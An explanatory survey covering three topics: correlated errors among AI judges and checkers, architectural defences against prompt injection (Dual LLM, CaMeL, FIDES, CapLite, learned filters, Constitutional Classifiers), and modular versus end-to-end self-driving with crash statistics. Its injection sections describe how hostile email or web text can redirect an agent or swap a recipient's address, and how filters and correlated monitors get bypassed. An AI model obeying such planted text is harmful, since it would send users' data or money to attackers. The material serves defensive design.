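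Here φ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. If each checker misses 10% of errors (q = 0.1) and φ = 0.39, then 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.09 = 4.5% of errors get past both, more than four times the 1% that would get past independent checkers.

Two copies of a model have the same weights. Different instructions can direct them to different parts of a problem, and random variation can lead them to different answers. But if the model learned something false about a programming library during training, the copy that writes the code and the copy that reviews it are likely to share that error, so both can fail for the same reason even though they are separate modules.

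Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

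The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is roughly

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more similar judges cannot raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas Kohli expected fewer than one if they had been independent. People also disagreed on some of these items, so a shared "error" may sometimes have been a reasonable minority reading. Kohli estimated that differences in item difficulty explained only a small part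 of the panel's shortfall.

Low correlation between every pair of checkers does not guarantee that a larger group is safe. Suppose there are four errors and three checkers, A, B and C. If A misses errors 1 and 2, B misses 1 and 3, and C misses 1 and 4, each checker misses half of the errors and each pair jointly misses a quarter, as if they were independent, but all three miss error 1. If A instead misses 2 and 3, B misses 2 and 4, and C misses 3 and 4, the figures for each checker and each pair are the same, but the group catches every error.

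Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same problem. All 67 models tested were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no router or vote that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 94.8% of these problems. Based on the correlations between pairs of models, the expected rate of shared failure was only 2.3%. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

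Discussion between agents may not restore the missing independence. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached almost complete agreement and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. It attributes the agreement partly to larger models arguing more persuasively, which makes other agents more likely to defer.

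A second checker is more likely to catch errors that the first one misses if it has different information or uses a different method, as an exact verifier does. A developer can measure this benefit by planting known errors and counting how many both checkers miss. If each checker misses 100 of 1,000 planted errors and their misses are independent, both should miss about 10 of the same errors. If both miss 45 of the same errors, replacing one with a different kind of checker may help more than adding a third checker of the same kind.

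## Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data

An agent that reads email and web pages takes in text from strangers, some of whom may be hostile. Having a second agent check its work gives limited protection, because the second agent often reads the same text. Designers can instead keep outside text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. The strictest designs guarantee that such text cannot add an action to the agent's plan, though the text may still contain false information. Agents with this protection also complete fewer tasks.

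### One stream for commands and data

A language model receives the user's request and any documents it needs as one sequence of tokens, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. If an email contains an instruction, the model may carry it out as if the user had given it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the name comes from an analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. Prompt injection is more dangerous when the model is an agent with access to someone's accounts, because it can then send files or make payments, whereas a chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer.

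Developers can train models to ignore instructions in untrusted data, but training cannot guarantee that they always will. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that no model of this kind can prevent every injection unless its architecture separates control from data. The proof combines three results: the model's internal representations do not reliably preserve where a token came from, attention lets outside text into the computations that determine what the model does, and training can cover only finitely many of the unlimited ways to say the same thing. The proof rules out only perfect prevention, so a model could still become very hard to mislead.

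### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into three parts. A privileged model reads the user's requests and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes information between the two models.

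When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller instructions to fetch the email, store it as VAR1 and have VAR1 summarised. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model receives only the variable names. The only other content it can receive is an answer from a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check before passing it on.

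The controller is a fixed filter that removes all outside text, whatever it contains, so nothing in an email can change what the privileged model decides to do. Willison nevertheless called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant worse to use. The design also fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request.

A further weakness became known two years later. If the user wants to send Bob a document and Bob's address is in an email, the quarantined model has to find the address. Hostile text in the email could make that model return a different address, which the privileged model would pass on without seeing it. The document would then go to the wrong person even though every step of the plan was correct.

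### CaMeL, step by step

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues addressed this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced a system called CaMeL. It keeps the two models and replaces the controller with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs and here also checks them. Suppose the user writes, "Send Bob the budget. His address is in my last email." Following Willison's description, the privileged model would write a short program like this:

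```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", email)
document = get_file("budget")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The privileged model finishes the program before any part of the system reads the email.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and records that the email came from an untrusted source.
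3. The quarantined model looks for Bob's address. Its answer must have the form of an email address, so it cannot return a paragraph of instructions.
4. The interpreter notes that the address comes from the email, which makes the address untrusted too. It can also record who may read the budget.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies the policy for email. If the address is already on the user's trusted list, the message goes out. If not, the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

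Like a shield, the interpreter can block an action, but its rules also depend on where each value came from. If hostile text has replaced Bob's address with a stranger's, the interpreter detects this at the last step and asks the user to approve the change. The user sees the same request if Bob has simply changed his address, and users who see many such requests tend to approve them all without reading. Someone also has to write the policies, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that each tool has its own, which becomes hard to manage in an organisation with hundreds of tools.

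### What the protection costs

AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, has 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings, and combines them with hostile text in 949 ways. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, used it to compare defences for GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they reported the published ones. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL on the same benchmark with 15 open models, 13 of which have 12 billion weights or fewer. A newer and different test comes from Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In its 90 cases, hostile text tries to alter a detail of the task the user requested, such as the size of a refund. They tested five larger models. The results were, in percent:

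| Test | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 83.0 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 59.4 | 24.9 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| Altered details, five models (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.3 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 1.3 |

The completion rates are for tasks without an attack. When hostile text was present, GPT-4o completed 50.0% of tasks with no defence and 54.5% with CaMeL, so the design reduces task completion most when there is no attack.

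On the third test, CaMeL blocked most attacks but also left the agent able to complete very few tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote this test's policies, which required values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields. Every task also required the agent to consult a source that an outsider controlled, which probably explains why it completed so few.

The open models struggled with the more basic task of writing programs that run. With eight of the 15, more than 15% of attempts ended without a working program, and with one model the figure was 68%. CaMeL lets the model try up to ten times to repair a program, which adds to token use. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. The increase in time can be proportionally larger. In *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL took 81.7 seconds per task with Qwen3-max, and an undefended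 agent took 6.3. ToolFence itself took 10.3 seconds, because ordinary code approves any action that matches a blueprint of the task and a model reviews only the rest.

CaMeL tends to fail safely. If the privileged model writes a faulty program, usually the only consequence is that the user's task fails. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, in which the model writes a list of permitted actions, and a mistake in that list can let an attack through. Progent allowed 676 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts, while CaMeL allowed 20, of which 17 occurred with the same small model.

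Their own design, CapLite, does not let the model write security rules. The model must commit to every action that changes something before it reads any outside text. Code then uses the tools' descriptions to identify the details that determine whom or what an action affects, such as a recipient or an amount. It requires each of these details to match a value in the user's request exactly. Bob's address appears only in the email, so CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm it. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded. CapLite completed 28.1% of tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, and used only 17,100 tokens for each. Nobody answered confirmation questions in the experiment, so tasks that needed confirmation counted as failures.

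### Labels on every piece of information

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes Microsoft's FIDES as another version of the two-model pattern. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built FIDES on information-flow control, a method that computer scientists have studied since the 1970s (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The method attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

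When the agent combines data, the stricter label wins. Anything that includes untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. Two policies use these labels:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only on the basis of trusted data.
- It may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

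The first policy soon stops an ordinary agent from making payments, because everything the agent decides after reading a single untrusted email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides any item that would lower the conversation's label and shows the planning model only a name for it, as in Willison's pattern.

CaMeL plans the whole task at the start, while FIDES plans one step at a time and can react to what it finds. For example, a user might ask FIDES to schedule a meeting if any recent email requests one. The quarantined model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no, which is one bit of information (a choice among eight options would be three bits). A policy can allow the planning model to see such an answer because it is too short to contain an instruction, but a hostile email can still make the answer wrong.

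Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, after the team excluded cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding data is therefore useful mainly because it lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. With the checks on, the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four settings fell from 84% to 42%, while FIDES completed 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

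The perfect security score depends on correct labels. The team marked a field as untrusted if the benchmark ever places an attack there. A company that installs such a system has no list of where attacks will appear, and any field it wrongly labels as trusted is unprotected.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

Many agents do not need to handle arbitrary requests, and simpler designs can protect them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six ways to apply it:

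| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a simple answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly included |
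| Two models | A privileged model plans, and a quarantined one reads | Change the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

In the map-reduce pattern, for instance, an agent that collects invoices can have a separate model decide whether each file is an invoice. An attacker can still write a file that the model mistakes for an invoice, but submitting a fake invoice would have the same effect. The last pattern guards against hostile users. If a customer tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount, the system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's words before the chatbot answers.

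### What the guarantees cover

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that the plan alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the details of those actions or the values that determine which branch of the plan runs. The two-model pattern guarantees only control-flow integrity. CaMeL and FIDES add some data-flow security, limited to what their policies cover.

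CapLite's guarantee is narrower. Outside text cannot add an action that changes something, nor can it set an action's recipient, amount or object to one that the user neither stated nor confirmed. Outside text can still affect dates, the wording of messages and the agent's final answer.

None of these designs can verify that permitted information is true. If a supplier lies about a delivery date in an email that an agent has to summarise for a manager, the agent takes the right steps and still passes on the lie. Zhang and colleagues call this misinformation if the supplier is the proper source for the date, and detecting it ordinarily takes independent evidence. They count it as prompt injection when the source has no authority over the matter, as when a buyer's message misstates the shop's refund policy. Tracking where a message came from is not enough to distinguish the two cases unless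 a policy also specifies who may decide the size of a refund.

An observer could also infer information from the order in which an agent uses its tools, or from timing, and Costa and colleagues exclude these leaks from their analysis. All of these systems trust the user's request, so they cannot correct a privileged model that misunderstands it.

Control-flow integrity protects agents less when they operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A policy can refer to an action like "send email" because its meaning is clear, but the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model write the whole plan in advance, with a branch for each situation it might meet. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Hostile text could not add a step, but misleading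 content on a web page could send the agent down the wrong branch. Neither of the two extra checks the team tried reliably prevented this.

The isolated agents remained fairly capable, though less so than the paper's headline figure suggests. The paper reports that they retained up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, which assumes that someone can pick out the right attempt. On the same 109 tasks, the success rate for a single attempt was 28%. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it sent the planning model the full history at every step.

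### Learned filters

The alternative is to have another model screen the text before the agent reads it. On AgentDojo, this looks better than CaMeL. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to remove suspicious content from every tool's output. No attack succeeded, and GPT-4o completed 74.1% of its tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar filter on their harder cases. The agents completed 98.0% of tasks, but 6.6% of attacks succeeded. The filter worked well against text that gave the agent a new goal and less well against false statements of fact, which look like ordinary data. An attacker can also keep trying until one attempt gets past the filter, so Willison considers a 99% detection rate inadequate for security.

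A learned filter may still be the best available option for some threats. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop users from extracting dangerous information, such as how to make chemical weapons. In these attacks, the hostile text is the user's own request, so separating it from outside data does not help, and no exact rule defines a dangerous answer.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) protects a language model with two classifiers. One screens the user's input. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and can stop it midway. To train them, the team started with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. A language model generated example questions and answers for each subject, and the team varied these by translating and rephrasing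 them. The training data also included a large collection of harmless conversations. In automated tests, the protected model refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about four conversations in 1,000.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that judges each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless by itself. This made the filter more robust but increased the compute it needed by about 50%, so the team added a lighter classifier that screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In one version, the first classifier used a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. The average compute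 was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the better classifier would use if it read everything.

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the protected model's internal activity, w and b are learned numbers, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed h. The whole system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the team's single classifier for questions and answers. In a trial on Anthropic's real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Attackers who adapt to a learned filter have usually found some way past it, although the best recent filters have made this much harder.

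## Modular and end-to-end designs in automated driving

Modular and end-to-end driving systems have both reached public roads on a large scale. Early systems split driving into modules that engineers built separately. An end-to-end system uses one trained network to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands. The leading companies now mix the two approaches, so their crash records are weak evidence of which is more robust. Simulator tests have not isolated the effect of the design either.

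### Six stages from sensor to steering

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) classes as modular both Boss, which Carnegie Mellon University entered in a US government competition for driverless cars, and Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving system. Suppose a car with such a pipeline comes up behind a cyclist who is approaching a parked van:

1. Sensing: cameras record the scene, often along with radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.
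2. Detection: a network finds a cyclist 20 metres ahead and a van 30 metres ahead.
3. Tracking: the system links detections over time and works out that the cyclist is moving at 5 metres per second.
4. Prediction: the cyclist will reach the van in about two seconds and will probably pull out to pass it.
5. Planning: the car should slow down and stay behind the cyclist.
6. Control: the system turns this plan into braking and steering commands.

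If each of the five stages after sensing is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the final output wrong, the whole chain is right 0.99⁵ = 95.1% of the time. It fails almost five times as often as a single stage. Real pipelines can do better, because a tracker can keep following a cyclist whom the detector briefly misses. They can also do worse, because a planner developed with perfect detections may work badly with faulty ones.

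Information also gets lost between stages. Suppose the detector is 45% sure that a shape by the road is a pedestrian but reports only objects above 50%. The planner then receives the same input as for an empty road, although a 45% chance of a pedestrian is a good reason to slow down. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that developers may tune a detector to a score that has little to do with driving well. For example, a score that counts every missed object equally gives the same penalty for missing a car parked behind a fence as for missing a child in the road.

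The pipeline's main advantage is that engineers can inspect what passes between its stages. If the car hits a cyclist, they can check whether the detector missed the cyclist or the planner failed to respond to the detection.

### One network that imitates drivers

In 2016, Nvidia's PilotNet learned to steer from front-camera images by imitating human drivers. The network has no separate detector whose threshold could discard a low-confidence pedestrian detection. But it still has to recognise pedestrians in some form, and it can make many of the same mistakes as a separate detector.

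Imitation lets errors accumulate in another way. People rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to recover. If the network steers slightly wrong, the camera shows a view that was rare in training, the next command is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. According to Guan and colleagues, ChauffeurNet (2019) addressed this by adding artificial disturbances to the training data, so that the network could learn to recover from them.

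A camera image also does not show whether the passenger wants to turn left or right at a junction, so later networks received a navigation command as well. Many now produce a path instead of a steering angle. A program can check whether a path leaves the road or crosses an obstacle, whereas the effect of a steering angle depends on the car's speed and position.

Tesla says it moved from a modular design to an end-to-end one. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who said that the modular approach was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult". For instance, a programmer would have to decide how long a car should wait behind a delivery van before crossing into the oncoming lane. A network can learn such judgements from drivers, but it can also learn their bad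 judgements. The British company Wayve also trains a single model for the whole task and argues that this model adapts more easily to new cities.

### Separate stages trained for the plan

UniAD (2023) keeps the stages of detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning but trains them together in one network. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that the stages are transformer modules connected by task queries, which are learned lists of numbers. A query can carry details that a box around a cyclist leaves out, such as a glance over the shoulder.

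In simplified form, joint training of this kind minimises

total error = planning error + a × detection error + b × prediction error + …

The weights a and b determine how much each intermediate task counts. Because the parts exchange numbers that vary smoothly, training can also use the planning error to adjust the detector. If the glance helps the planner, training strengthens the parts of the network that detect it. Setting a and b to zero leaves an ordinary end-to-end network, whose intermediate outputs may not be meaningful to a person. Blocking the planning error from reaching the earlier parts gives something close to the old pipeline.

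In *UniTeD*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let perception and planning influence each other. Their network starts with noisy guesses about the surrounding objects and the car's path, then refines them together over several steps. They report better results on several benchmarks than earlier designs, including those that planned from the fixed output of a separate perception network.

Guan and colleagues warn that joint training can make a fault harder to trace, because every part has adapted to the others. A jointly trained network may also learn a shortcut, such as predicting that the car will keep its current speed and direction, and make little use of its cameras.

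These designs have blurred the meaning of "end-to-end". Researchers usually call UniAD and two similar systems end-to-end, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* places them close to a hybrid category. Guan and colleagues consider it more useful to ask which intermediate outputs should remain visible for safety checks and debugging. A system can expose a list of objects or a map of free space and still have all its parts trained for the final plan.

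### Waymo's learned driver and its checker

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes a mixture of modular and end-to-end design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its model has two encoders. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and the other is a slower vision-language model for unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire in the next lane, for example, the road ahead may be physically clear, but the second encoder can signal that the car should take another route. A decoder uses the output of both encoders to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path.

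The model's parts exchange learned lists of numbers, and training adjusts all the parts together, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads. A separate validation layer checks each proposed path before the car follows it.

Waymo rejects both highly modular and purely end-to-end designs in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company found that a large collection of narrow modules, which it calls "modular spaghetti", became impossible to maintain as the system grew. It also considers a network that goes straight from pixels to steering too hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, criticised competitors in Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car cannot simply reload after a mistake.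 Neither statement includes an experiment comparing the designs.

The validation layer resembles a shield because it checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. However, Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so it may make mistakes that a program with fixed rules would not. According to the 2025 statement, the model that proposes the path also supplies objects and signals used to validate it, so the layer may miss whatever the model misses.

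The same concern applies to the Critic, a model that looks for faults in Waymo's driving and that the company presents as a safeguard against the driving model "grading its own homework". Waymo adapted the driving model, the Critic and the simulator in which it tests them from one foundation model, and models with a common origin tend to share errors.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's published analysis of its crashes covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This rate is 82% lower, equivalent to 841 fewer crashes. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% lower, but this figure is based on only about three crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

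The human figure includes an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The reduction was larger for crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes and the company expected 404 from human drivers, than for front-to-rear crashes, where they had 88 against an expected 169.

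An independent study found a smaller but still large reduction in a broader category of crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation. They counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

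Neither result means that the cars can handle every kind of road. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and that another appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The human benchmark in Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure is weak evidence of how safely its cars drive there.

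A construction closure is a case of changed data, since a lane that was open yesterday is now shut. Waymo uses detailed stored maps as one input among several, so its sensors can in principle correct an outdated map. The system also has to recognize that cones mark a closed lane, because the lane may be physically empty and a collision check alone would then not reject a path into it.

A fault can be hard to fix even in a system with visible intermediate outputs, as these incidents show. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May, and the department imposed its November order after earlier restrictions and corrective actions failed to prevent a recurrence. It is unclear from the incidents which part of the system failed.

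### Data on end-to-end fleets

Comparable figures for end-to-end fleets do not exist, because Waymo is the only major US operator that publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail to calculate crash rates. Tesla has released a total, which Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, reports as a company claim from July 2026.

Even if "notable" covers every injury crash, 380,000 miles is too short a distance to show that the cars are safer than people. At the human rate in Waymo's analysis, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have an average of 0.38 × 3.77 = 1.43 injury crashes over that distance. If crashes happen independently, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a chance of e^(−1.43), or about 24%, of having none.

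Tesla has far more data from cars with a person at the wheel, but these are harder to interpret. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving the company's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal. The count doesn't include the miles driven, so it doesn't give a crash rate. Drivers are also supposed to supervise the software and may prevent many of its mistakes from becoming crashes.

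Two opposing claims rely on such data. Tesla maintains that cars using its Full Self-Driving software have about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, argues that crashes have recently risen faster than miles driven. This may be partly due to city driving, which is more complex and now accounts for 42% of the software's miles, up from 36% a year earlier. The crash rate could therefore rise without any change in the software.

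Even with better mileage data, comparing Waymo and Tesla would not show whether modular or end-to-end design is safer. Both companies now train much of their systems end to end. Waymo adds lidar, radar, detailed maps and a validation layer, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. They also operate in different areas, and a person supervises the system for most of Tesla's miles. If Waymo's cars were safer, any of these differences could be the reason.

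Some of Waymo's own conclusions have the same problem. The company argues that its 200 million miles make clear that cameras alone are not enough. Its cars drove those miles with all three kinds of sensor, so the record is evidence that the combination works but cannot show how they would have done with cameras alone.

### Comparisons in simulators

Simulators can give every system the same roads and traffic, but the type of test also matters. An open-loop test replays a recorded drive and measures how far the system's proposed path is from the human driver's. It can penalise a safe alternative, such as passing a parked van slightly earlier, and the system never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. In a closed-loop test, the system drives and must deal with those results. UniAD's original results come mainly from open-loop tests, so they are weak evidence about robustness on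 the road.

Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, ran eight systems in CARLA, a closed-loop simulator. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route that a system completes by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each violation or collision. A car that completes 90% of a route with a factor of 0.5 scores 45. The average scores were:

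| System | Design | Input | Whole routes | Single scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | End-to-end | Camera and lidar | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| InterFuser | End-to-end with a safety module | Cameras and lidar | 25.4 | 25.5 |
| TCP | End-to-end | Camera | 21.9 | 14.7 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Learned planner | Exact data from the simulator | 75.1 | 53.0 |
| CaRL | Learned planner | Exact data from the simulator | 74.4 | 42.8 |
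| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | Exact data from the simulator | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Joint prediction and planning | Map and positions of other vehicles | 27.6 | 29.8 |
| MTR+MPC | Separate prediction and planning | Map and positions of other vehicles | 20.4 | 30.4 |

The three best systems on whole routes got the position of everything directly from the simulator, so they did not need perception. Their lead over TF++ is therefore no evidence for separate planning modules. In single scenarios, TF++ did slightly better than all three, even though it had to work from sensor data.

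Among the three systems that used sensors, InterFuser, which has an explicit safety module, came second, far behind TF++. But the two systems differ in many other ways, so the result does not show that safety modules are useless.

The last two rows come closest to comparing joint and separate designs, and neither design clearly performs better. MTR+MPC completed 89.8% of its routes on average, but violations and collisions reduced its factor to 0.20. The prediction network in MTR+MPC was trained on Waymo's recordings, and Diffusion-Planner came from a different benchmark, so each system may have lost accuracy when moved to CARLA.

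Other recent tests of end-to-end driving have mixed results. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) reports that an end-to-end planner using real sensor recordings could compete with rule-based planners given perfect perception, but the surrounding traffic in that test did not react to the car. *nuCarla* (2025) lists results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, where two designs that closely combine perception and planning succeeded on only 35.01% and 33.85% of routes. Guan and colleagues also cite Fail2Drive, which pairs familiar scenes with altered versions. Strong models sometimes did much worse on the altered scenes, even when their average scores looked good.

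A fairer experiment would use one network and one set of recordings. Researchers could train the network with and without passing the planning error back to the earlier stages, then run each version with and without a safety checker. Testing all four combinations on the same altered scenes would show whether joint training or the checker protects better against changed data. Switching off a camera in each combination would separately test robustness to damage.
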